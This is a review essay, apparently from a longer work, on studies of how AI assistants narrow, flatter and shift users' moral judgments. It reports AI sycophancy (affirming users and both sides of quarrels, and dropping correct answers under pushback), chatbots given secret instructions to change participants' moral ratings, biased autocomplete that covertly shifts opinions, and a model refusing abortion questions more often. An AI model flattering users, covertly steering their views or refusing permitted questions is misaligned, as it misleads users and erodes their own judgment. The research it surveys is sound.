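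Each model's score was the gap between how often it judged something acceptable and the percentage of people who did. If 60 percent of people found something acceptable and a model did so 85 percent of the time, the gap was 25 points. The best GPT models averaged about 25 points, and Claude models averaged 28. The gaps were small where nearly everyone agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the GPT models' gap rose to about 34 points because they mostly gave the same answer, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. Their answers still showed some variety, since a model that gave the same answer every time would have had a gap of 50 points on an evenly divided dilemma.

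The models' explanations drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values in each explanation and sorted them into 60 groups, which five people then checked. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, while the top ten for people made up 35.2 percent. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, so the models used common human values but repeated them more often, especially autonomy, which accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

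The comparison shows what happens when many people consult the same adviser. Someone who posts on the forum gets a few dozen opinions that appeal to quite different values, while someone who asks an assistant gets one opinion, and the next person with a similar problem gets much the same one. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, though, because it sets one model, asked about 32 times, against about 32 different people, any of whom would also have repeated themselves if asked that often. It doesn't show that a model's answer is narrower or worse than a typical commenter's.

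The narrowness is partly a default that developers could change. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with sets of values that people tend to raise on the topic, the match with human judgments improved by 64.3 percent, though the variety of values rose by only 13.1 percent. Telling models to answer as people of various ages and genders did not help.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) measures how much weight models give to different values, which counting the values they mention does not show. It uses 116 short scenarios from an earlier survey of Americans. The scenarios follow moral foundations theory, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In a loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In a care scenario,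 a teenager chuckles at an amputee on the subway. Respondents rate each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

Kirgis gave the scenarios to 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. On average, though, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. In Haidt's theory, this pattern is typical of political liberals. The largest difference was on loyalty. Kirgis suggests that models may judge disloyalty more leniently because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly, but he did not test this.

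A third way to find out what a model values is to make it choose between two options. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums on careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, in this case fulfilment and stability, and the researchers grouped more than two thousand values under four headings. They then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash pick an option in every dilemma, and counted how often the models favoured each kind of value.

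"Benevolence and connection" won least often in all three models. "Exploration and growth" beat both it and "security and stability". The models did respond to context, favouring security more and growth less in women's advice than in career advice. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show that the models neglect relationships more than people do. Perhaps most readers of these forums would also tell a bored clerk to move to the city. Making each option stand for a single value also hides mixed motives, since someone may stay in a small town out of love for her parents as well as fear of change.

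The three studies may seem to disagree about care because they group values differently. Care was the second most common value in the models' explanations in Russo and colleagues' data, and Kirgis found models unusually severe about cruelty, but Chen and colleagues found that benevolence usually lost. Chen and colleagues' "benevolence and connection" includes commitment, loyalty and "perseverance in love", while their "exploration and growth" includes autonomy. One consistent reading is that these models treat hurting people as seriously wrong and give great weight to people's freedom to run their own lives, but give less weight to ties and obligations that limit that freedom. A promise to a dead brother is such an obligation, so an assistant with this profile might well have put Doreen's promise last without treating the dead as a special case.

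Whether that profile is a fault is itself a moral question. Someone who thinks loyalty mostly keeps people in bad jobs and bad marriages would welcome it. But people on either side can object that users aren't told about the profile, and that considerations which rarely come up can't prompt users to revise their views.

### How alike the companies' models are

A user could escape one model's leanings by consulting another, if different companies' models differ. The evidence that they do is mixed, and depends on whether one compares general tendencies or particular verdicts.

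These tendencies are widely shared across models. In the status quo study, the choice of chatbot accounted for only 6.2 percent of the variation in answers. The three models in Chen and colleagues' study come from an American start-up, a Chinese company and Google, and all three put benevolence and connection last. Russo and colleagues pooled the answers of all their models, hoping their differences would offset each one's narrowness. Pooling reduced the gap from human judgments only to 22 points, from 25 for the best single models, so the models must share many errors.

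They disagree more on particular cases. Any two of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four models gave the same verdict on 63 to 77 percent of posts. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because more than half of all verdicts blamed the other person. Kirgis also found that models from the same company weighed the foundations similarly, and differently from other companies' models. Most OpenAI models formed a group of their own, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American average. This suggests that companies' training choices affect how their models weigh the foundations, although Kirgis could not trace the differences to any stage of training.

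So if Doreen tried a second assistant, she might well hear a different verdict about the boat, but probably in similar terms. The disagreement would help her notice that the question is open, but would be less help in noticing a consideration that neither assistant tends to bring up.

Most of the models in these studies are one or more generations old, but the few comparisons across generations don't suggest that the tendencies are fading. According to ScholarPeer, two models from 2026 favoured existing policies just as the older ones did. Kirgis found that for almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average, with less regard for loyalty and authority. This doesn't necessarily make them worse, since the American average isn't a standard of moral truth. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, models that reason at length before answering, such as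 DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the format changed, not far below the rate for ordinary models.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the merits of the case don't justify it. This differs from the problem of assistants sharing the same values, because a sycophantic assistant adopts the view of whoever is asking.

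The best-known study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, compared the responses of eleven models with those of people and found that the models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often. In related work, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite, Cheng and colleagues gave models opposing accounts of the same Reddit conflicts, and the models affirmed both sides in nearly half the cases. In some of those conflicts, neither side may have been at fault, so affirming both was not necessarily a mistake. But a person who wants to know whether she owes her sister an apology learns little from an assistant that would have reassured the sister too.

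Cheng and colleagues also tested how sycophancy affects users. In one of their experiments, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. The sycophantic assistant raised participants' belief that they were in the right by 1.06 points on the study's rating scale (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 1.3) and lowered their stated likelihood of trying to repair the conflict by 0.51 points (roughly 0.25 to 0.78). These estimates are adjusted for age, personality and attitudes to AI, among other things.

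The experiment compares two assistants, so part of the difference may come from the less agreeable one making people more contrite than they would have been on their own. It also measured intentions, and people often apologise earlier or later than they intend. Still, it studied participants' real quarrels, which is rare in this field, and the effect on their sense of being right is large. By the reasons test, this effect looks like corruption wherever the assistant would have agreed regardless of what happened, because its agreement then carries no information about who was right.

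Participants rated the sycophantic version's answers higher, trusted it more on moral matters and were more willing to use it again. This fits the user ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, and it gives even a company that doesn't train on ratings a commercial reason to leave some sycophancy in.

Models also change their answers under pushback. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (November 2026) reported on a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly dropped established scientific facts about the climate when users objected. Changing an answer is sometimes right, so models need to distinguish good corrections from unfounded objections.

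In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models, from small versions of Llama to GPT-4o, questions with two possible answers. They added a claim, with no supporting argument, that experts or a large majority favoured one answer. On factual questions, strongly worded claims favouring the right answer corrected 40.2 percent of the models' mistakes, while those favouring the wrong answer turned 31.8 percent of their correct answers into wrong ones. On moral questions, the figures were nearly equal, at 36.8 and 37.1 percent. Kim and Flanigan call this "directional blindness", meaning that the models followed good and bad moral pressure about equally.

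That conclusion is doubtful because, before any pressure, the models matched the "right" moral answers from a benchmark called ETHICS only 50.3 percent of the time, no better than chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, they are sorted into "correct" and "mistaken" at random, and a note against an answer should flip it equally often in either group. Near-equal rates would therefore appear even in a model with excellent moral judgment by some other standard. Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, but by their own counts those answers also matched the benchmark only about 51 percent of the time. Chance-level scores despite this agreement suggest that something went wrong with the answer key, or with turning the original questions into two-option ones.

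The size of the effect is more trustworthy than its direction. Adding a note that merely claimed what experts or most people think overturned more than a third of moral answers on average, ranging from about one in nine for Llama-3.1-70B to about two in three for GPT-4o-mini. When Kim and Flanigan had the models write a sentence or two of reasoning first, the average rose to about half. In most of the moral cases they examined, the reasoning included the note's claim. In one response, the reasoning was that staying up late to help a boss must be morally fine because people generally accept it. Asking these models for reasons therefore often produced a justification for whichever answer the note favoured.

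Sycophancy also depends on the role a model takes on. When the models in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study were instructed to act as judges, they sided against writers who defended themselves, which is the reverse of flattery. Without that instruction, the same models rarely blamed the user. An assistant can be strict when a user asks for a ruling and indulgent when she just describes what happened, which is what people in the middle of a quarrel usually do.

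### How shared reasons and agreement can coexist

Assistants' tendency to bring the same few values to every conversation and their tendency to agree with each user can both affect users, because a person's reasons for a verdict can change while the verdict stays the same. Agreement should leave users' verdicts where they were, but hearing the same few values could still make their reasons more similar.

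Suppose two sisters disagree about their father, who has dementia and wants to stay at home. Ruth, who has been caring for him, thinks he should move. Miriam, who lives abroad, thinks Ruth is abandoning him. Each asks an assistant about it. Ruth is told that her own well-being matters and that she is entitled to set limits, while Miriam is told that her father's autonomy matters and that she is right to speak up for him. Both sisters become more confident in their views after reasoning about well-being and autonomy, but neither assistant has mentioned what children owe their parents or what Ruth promised their mother.

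An assistant can keep to a short list of values and still find support for whatever the user already thinks, because values like autonomy and well-being are flexible. In most family conflicts, for example, each side can cite somebody's freedom in its favour.

The studies above are consistent with this explanation, though none of them tested it. The clearest sign comes from another subject. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) measured the environmental attitudes of 31 models and found that they were unrelated to a model's country of origin, size or release date, but shifted towards the user's stated ideology. A direct test would give models both sides' accounts of the same conflicts, as Cheng and colleagues did, and then count the values in each answer, as Russo and colleagues did. If the explanation is right, the two answers would often reach opposite verdicts by appealing to the same values.

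Alternatively, a sycophantic assistant might agree with users' values as well as their verdicts, answering someone who writes about duty to her parents in terms of duty. In that case, the narrow list of values would mainly influence people who say little about what they value or haven't made up their minds. Examples include MacAskill and Davidson's undecided voter and anyone asking about a question they have never considered, such as what people owe to digital minds. On those questions, users have no verdict for the assistant to agree with, so its defaults could have the most influence.

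Researchers who asked Ruth and Miriam only whether their father should move would find the sisters as far apart as before, and might conclude that assistants had no effect on them. Comparing the sisters' reasons, however, could show that those reasons had become more alike. Their disagreement would also be harder to resolve by seeking reflective equilibrium, because each sister's assistant has supplied a principle that fits the judgment she started with.

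## What experiments show about changed moral judgments

Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five others. They reworded the question several times and started a new conversation for each version. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then tested whether these answers changed what people thought (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023).

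In the experiment, Americans each considered one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would hit the switch but would not push the stranger. Before deciding, each participant read one of ChatGPT's answers. Some read that it came from an AI chatbot, others that it came from a moral advisor.

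The advice changed judgments in both versions, and naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference. In the bridge version, the advice determined which judgment the majority gave. Eighty percent of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the judgments they believed they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. Random assignment should have made the groups alike, so at least some participants were wrong about how much the advice had influenced them. Only 67 percent thought the other participants would have reached the same judgment without advice.

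The size of the effect is less certain. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion beforehand, but people who remember advice may also have taken it more seriously. Every participant read some advice, so the results show how far apart two opposite arguments left people, but not how far either argument moved them from what they would have thought without advice.

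Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT corrupts its users' moral judgment. The reversal test supports this claim, because participants' views depended on which answer ChatGPT happened to give. The reasons test gives a less clear result. Both sides of the bridge case have serious arguments, and someone who has just read one has some reason to move towards its conclusion. But participants didn't know that ChatGPT would as readily have argued the opposite. Knowing this would have given them a reason to move less.

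Human advice seems to work similarly. In two follow-up studies with 1,925 people, Ikeda (2024, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*) found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, though decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift. Wolff's doctoral dissertation (2026, *What Should (A)I Do?*) compared AI and human advice in four studies of life-and-death dilemmas and everyday choices, and found no meaningful difference in any of them. When an AI and a person gave conflicting advice, participants were guided by its content and by how helpful they found it. If an assistant is about as persuasive as a friend, its effect on users depends on how its advice differs from the friend's and how often they ask for it.

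### Chatbots that argue from duty or from consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots change people's wider moral outlook, which a judgment about a single trolley problem can't show. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from duties, such as the duty not to kill, and the other from consequences, favouring whatever did the most good overall.

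In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on three occasions. The first time, they worked alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, before judging it. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The discussions averaged two or three exchanges per dilemma.

The researchers measured people's outlook with process dissociation, a method psychologists borrowed from memory research. Someone who refuses to push the stranger in an ordinary trolley question may feel strongly about not harming people, or may just care little about the number of deaths. Researchers can't tell which from a single refusal, and process dissociation deals with this problem.

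The method uses pairs of dilemmas. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) gives the example of a driver who can avoid a mother and child only by swerving into an old woman. Swerving would violate a duty but have better consequences. In the matching dilemma, swerving would hit a group of children, so it would be wrong on both counts.

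Researchers then calculate two scores from how often a person answers "unacceptable" in each kind of dilemma:

- U, the concern for consequences, is the rate when duty and consequences agree minus the rate when they conflict.
- D, the concern for duty, is the conflict rate divided by (1 − U).

The formulas assume that a person answers based on consequences with probability U and otherwise rejects the harm out of duty with probability D. The rate of rejecting harm should then be (1 − U) × D when duty and consequences conflict, and U + (1 − U) × D when they agree. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives U.

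Suppose a woman answers "unacceptable" in nine of the ten dilemmas where duty and consequences agree and in five of the ten where they conflict. Her U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her D is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. If a chatbot persuades her to accept one more harm in the conflict dilemmas, her U rises to 0.5 and her D falls to 0.80. If it instead persuades her to reject one more harm in each set of dilemmas, her U stays at 0.4 and her D rises to 1, the maximum.

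In the first study, each chatbot strengthened the concern it argued from and left the other roughly unchanged. The averages below appear to be standardised, since an unstandardised D can't be negative.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty | U | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | D | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
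| Consequences | U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Psychologists often express such differences as d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The groups differed by d = 0.90 on D and d = 0.98 on U right after the conversations, and by 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks later. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.90 means that the average person in one group scored higher than about 82 percent of the other group. With a d of 0.53, the figure is about 70 percent.

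Both groups answered the dilemmas repeatedly, so repetition can't explain these gaps. But the first study had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show how much of each group's change came from reconsidering the dilemmas.

Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, tested the measure on 1,010 people and found its scores too unreliable for comparing individuals. They also object that it gives equal weight to very different dilemmas, from swerving into an old woman to killing the young Hitler to prevent a world war. A few answers can change D sharply. In the example above, two changed answers out of twenty raised the woman's score from 0.83 to the maximum. Kunnari and colleagues accept that averaging over many people can cancel out such errors, so their criticism weakens group comparisons less than claims about any one participant.

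The two-week result needs more caution, because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time. Someone who remembered the argument about one dilemma could repeat its conclusion without having changed her mind about anything else. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this effect of memory, and they take the persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But people may well remember for two weeks how they resolved a dilemma about killing someone.

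Wolff's results also differ from theirs. In Wolff's first study, duty-based advice on nine dilemmas reliably increased duty-based choices, but advice based on consequences had little effect. Perhaps arguments from consequences persuade people only in a conversation, where the chatbot can answer their objections to sacrificing someone, but neither project tested this.

### Whether the change carries over to new questions

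For their second study, Lyu and colleagues recruited Americans and added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The final sample was 274 people. Compared with the control group, people who had talked with the duty chatbot scored higher on D (d = 0.77) and lower on U (d = −0.75). People who had talked with the consequences chatbot scored higher on U (d = 0.67) and about the same on D.

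Everyone then rated 11 new policies that a local government might introduce, including free choice on abortion, compulsory organ donation and the torture of terrorists. The researchers estimated how much the duty chatbot, by raising D, had changed each rating. This indirect effect lowered people's intention to vote for all 11 policies and their agreement with 10 of them. The largest drop on the seven-point scales was about half a point (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 0.9), in agreement with the abortion policy. Most of the others were between 0.2 and 0.3 points. The consequences chatbot had no significant indirect effect on the ratings of any policy.

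This is the study's best evidence that talking about some moral questions can change people's views on others, but it rests on a strong assumption. The researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots but not to levels of D, so anything that makes a person reject both harms in dilemmas and new policies would also produce the link.

The estimates imply that the duty chatbot reduced people's support for torture, but also for banning guns, drafting soldiers and legalising prostitution. A libertarian theory of rights would imply opposing the draft and supporting legal prostitution, while a religious theory might imply the reverse, so neither seems to explain the whole pattern. Lyu and colleagues attribute it to a preference for inaction, since people who endorse a new policy risk sharing the blame for something wrong.

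That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the evidence that participants learned anything about duty. D rises when someone rejects more harms of both kinds, so it would also rise in a person who had only become more reluctant to approve of anything. Kunnari and colleagues mention a later version of the method that scores the preference for inaction separately, which would help distinguish reluctance from a change in views about duty. If reluctance is the main effect, the duty chatbot pushed its users in the same direction as assistants that favour existing policies.

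### Pushing people towards the middle

Lyu and colleagues' chatbots argued from the same principles with everyone. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues tested a chatbot that chose which way to argue based on what each person had just said. They asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, aged 23 on average, to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts included a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and a manager promoting a relative who is bad at the job.

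After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change their minds. If someone had rated the act above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors such as pressure on the person or good motives. If someone had rated it below 5, the chatbot brought up considerations such as lasting harm. For the other four acts, a second chatbot made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each act again after the conversation, and all eight once more 14 to 16 days later.

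Judgments moved in both directions. Among the 26 people whose lenient ratings the chatbot tried to raise, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 straight after the conversation and was 4.67 at the follow-up. Among the 47 whose harsh ratings it tried to lower, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. The average for acts followed by small talk stayed near 5.5. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, but they found no significant difference between the second and third ratings. The chatbot had a weaker and less consistent effect on how much punishment people wanted.

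These numbers are hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where ratings tend to drift anyway. Someone who gives an act an 8 in an irritable moment, for example, will probably rate it a little lower next time. This drift, called regression to the mean, doesn't show up in the control group's average because the falls in high ratings offset the rises in low ones.

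In their supplement, Teng and colleagues respond by splitting the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Immediately after the conversations, only the ratings the chatbot had tried to change were different. So the conversations did change judgments, although the result for harsh ratings only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. The researchers compared the second rating with the third, taken two weeks later, rather than the first with the third. Over those two weeks, control ratings that had begun above 5 fell significantly, while the ones the chatbot had lowered held steady. The researchers take this as a sign of lasting persuasion. But if the chatbot group's ratings fell at once and the control ratings fell later, the gap between them narrowed, and some or all of the chatbot's effect may have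 disappeared by the end. For ratings that began below 5, the two sets didn't differ significantly in how they changed. A better test would compare the first and third ratings across both matched sets.

Lyu and colleagues' study gives better evidence that such changes can last for two weeks. Their two groups started with similar scores, so drift towards the average would have affected both about equally and couldn't explain the later difference between them.

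Teng and colleagues also infer that participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence from the fact that participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This is indirect evidence at best, since someone can like a chatbot and find it convincing but still notice that it is influencing them.

### Influence through help with writing

Doreen asked her assistant for help with a letter, and her view of promises changed as she worked on the drafts, though she never debated promises with it. The experiments closest to her case involve software that suggests how to finish a sentence. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published them in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

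*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which they could insert by pressing a key. The researchers had set the model to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

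People who saw the suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. They also moved more than people who had only read the arguments. Even the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions shifted towards the AI's position, although people who disagree with a suggestion are presumably more likely to reject it. An average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved a little or that half the participants moved a full point.

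The second experiment used GPT-4 and covered four topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. The researchers had recorded participants' views weeks earlier, so they could track how each person's views changed. Participants who saw the AI's suggestions moved towards its bias, while the control group's views did not change.

Most participants didn't notice the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who received AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in views. This weakens the case for relying on disclaimers. It also complicates the endorsement test, because people who keep their new view after learning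 about an influence may endorse the view or may be unable to undo the influence.

Nobody yet knows why the suggestions worked. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may have changed their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had the AI's side of the argument freshest in mind. In the first two cases, the change would fail the reasons test, because having written something is no reason to believe it. In the third, people would have been weighing reasons, but from a lopsided selection, much as Doreen did. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so they don't show whether her new view would have lasted the month.

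### Who changes their mind

Older people might be more open to influence, because they tire of complicated arguments or because the technology is new to them. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants judged both versions of the trolley problem. An experimenter then reminded them of each answer and showed them a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument against it. Participants read the argument aloud and then judged again.

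Thirty-two percent of participants changed sides on the switch version and 37 percent on the bridge version. The figures were 39 and 41 percent among older people, and 23 and 32 percent among younger people. The age difference in changing sides was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but older people's ratings moved significantly further than younger people's on the switch version. On the bridge version, the older people who changed sides scored lower on nearly all of the cognitive tests.

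These figures are hard to attribute to AI or to age. No participants judged the dilemmas twice without reading a counterargument, so some may have changed their answers anyway. On the six-point scale, changing sides could mean moving one step, from "somewhat appropriate" to "somewhat inappropriate". Only 12 percent of the older group had ever used a language model, compared with 84 percent of the younger group, so unfamiliarity could explain part of the age difference. The study also didn't compare AI counterarguments with human ones. Wolff's fourth study did include human advisers, and people who had already decided were about as likely to change their minds after advice from a person as after advice from an AI.

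In Tamura and colleagues' study, how difficult people had found the dilemma predicted who changed sides. On the switch version, so did how unsure they were of their first answer. Trust in AI and experience of using it did not predict who changed sides. Ikeda also found no link with trust, though people who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced.

This is partly appropriate, since people who are unsure have more reason to listen. But if the pattern extends beyond trolley problems, it supports the suspicion that assistants influence people most where they haven't made up their minds, and users who distrust AI would be no less susceptible than others.

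### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Most of these experiments used AI output that researchers had selected or designed to favour one side. Ordinary assistants are not usually instructed to favour a side, and instructions can affect how persuasive a model is. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes a test of nineteen models on more than 700 political issues. Prompting and further training made the models significantly more persuasive but less accurate.

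Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events changed readers' social and political opinions, even though nobody had designed the summaries to persuade. The sycophancy experiment by Cheng and colleagues is closer to everyday life than experiments that use trolley problems, because participants brought their own quarrels.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the largest study of undirected conversation. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters used the model as a discussion partner on policy proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44 percent of the people who had them said afterwards that the model had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average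 person's rating moved by 0.94 points on questions of US politics and 1.30 points on questions about AI. Some of that movement is probably just people giving inconsistent answers when asked twice. The researchers call the shifts modest compared with those from models told to persuade.

Hewitt and colleagues also asked whether the models' influence was good. They compared it with the effects of four deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. On average, the models moved people in similar directions to the polls, while conversations about travel did not. This is evidence against assuming that undirected influence corrupts people's views, but it is limited because people can reach the same view through a worse process, as the researchers acknowledge. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats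 and Republicans, but the models didn't. More than half of the 65 proposals were about how chatbots should behave, and few of the others were the kind of moral questions people might postpone.

A ten-minute conversation is also a poor guide to the effects of years of use. The effects might add up as an assistant returns to the same few values across conversations. They might also fade between conversations, or cancel out as users hear other views from family and friends. Two-week follow-ups are too short to show which of these happens. All the models tested are also older than the ones most people now use, and newer models might be more persuasive or better at presenting the other side.

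No published experiment appears to have tracked people's moral views through months of ordinary use. Month-long trials are practical. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes one in which people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, but it studied whether they preferred support from an AI or a person. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment comparing unrestricted use with use of an assistant told to give balanced perspectives. It sets out two opposite predictions, that assistants will moderate people's politics by exposing them to more arguments, or that they will reflect users' existing views back at them. That experiment would measure political attitudes rather than moral views, and it would have to account for participants' years of earlier use.

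Researchers can't easily make up for the missing experiments by looking back. Metaxa and Engler point out that companies change their models often, sometimes without announcing it, and that nobody can later find out how a model would have answered a question if no one recorded its answer at the time. If a survey in 2030 found that people took promises to the dead less seriously, historians might have no way to check what assistants had been telling those people. Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, puts the same questions to models every week and keeps the answers. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded that GPT-5 was refusing to answer questions about abortion more often. The increase was gone a week later. Such records can show how a model generally answered, but they may not show what any particular person was told, because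 assistants increasingly remember their users and adapt to them.

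## Whether users weigh reasons or defer, and what happens to their own judgment

Someone who changes her mind after taking advice may have understood why the advice was right, or she may have accepted it because of who or what gave it. Most persuasion experiments count both as the same result. The difference matters for later reflection, because someone who accepted a conclusion only on trust has little to draw on when she re-examines it.

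### Deference and understanding

Moral deference means holding a moral view because a source says so, not because one sees the reasons for it. The philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives the example of someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody minds if he asks a friend whether animals can suffer and takes her word for it, or if he asks for her arguments and thinks them over. But if he asks her whether eating meat is wrong and just takes her word that it is, something seems amiss. *A plea for moral deference* lists the words philosophers have used to describe this, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

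Hills argues that he may have gained knowledge but lacks moral understanding. She treats understanding why an act is wrong as a set of abilities. People who understand can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also get from the reason to the conclusion and back, and do the same in similar cases. These abilities take practice, like riding a bicycle, so one person usually can't pass them on just by telling another person something.

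She thinks understanding matters partly because it lets people act for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but he isn't responding to what makes it right. Understanding also lets people judge new cases. This matters more for later reflection, which will have to deal with questions few people have considered, such as what humans owe to digital minds. Someone who believes eating meat is wrong only because a chatbot said so has no way to tell whether this applies to oysters or to meat grown in a vat. If they believed it because animals suffer, they would at least know to check whether either involves suffering.

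Deference also makes it harder to reach reflective equilibrium, because a view that a person adopts by deferring may be unconnected to their other beliefs. Hills discusses a similar worry from the philosopher Robert Howell, but points out that such a view may fit the person's other beliefs well, and that trusting a reliable source can be a first step towards understanding.

### If the adviser knows better

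The obvious argument for deferring to a more reliable adviser is that it gives people more correct views. If an assistant answers a kind of moral question correctly 90 percent of the time and its user does so 70 percent of the time, she will be wrong three times as often if she relies on her own judgment. Those mistakes may harm other people or animals, and thinking for herself does little to lessen that harm.

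Hills describes a case from the philosopher Karen Jones that supports this reply. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising less obvious cases, and he can't always see why women call a man sexist. Jones thinks he should take their word. Hills agrees that some people do better to defer, and she compares them to drinkers who can't stop at one glass of wine and so shouldn't copy the temperate person who can. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) goes further, granting that testimony gives people knowledge at best, not understanding, but arguing that this makes deference less than ideal rather than bad, since people wouldn't understand more by ignoring a reliable source.

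Another philosopher, Paulina Sliwa, thinks the examples create the impression that deference is wrong. Whether to eat meat is so controversial that it is hard to identify a reliable person to ask. In other examples, the person asking seems to want to avoid responsibility. Without these features, Sliwa sees nothing wrong with taking someone's word on a moral question. Hills accepts that these features partly explain why deference seems wrong, but doubts that they fully explain it.

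The reply from reliability is convincing about single decisions, especially urgent ones. It is a weaker defence of regularly deferring to today's assistants, whose verdicts on close cases can change with the wording of the question. It also hardly applies to choices that have no correct answer for an adviser to know. Benjamin Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, discusses what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, in which neither option is better and a person has to commit herself to one. Some decisions about a dying parent's care may be like this. The reply also depends on people deferring more to good advisers than to bad ones, which experiments can test.

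### Experiments on deference

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, report three experiments with people in the UK. They reasoned that if people defer because they trust an adviser, a more trustworthy adviser should change their minds more, and that if people weigh the adviser's reasons, advice with good reasons should persuade them more than advice with none.

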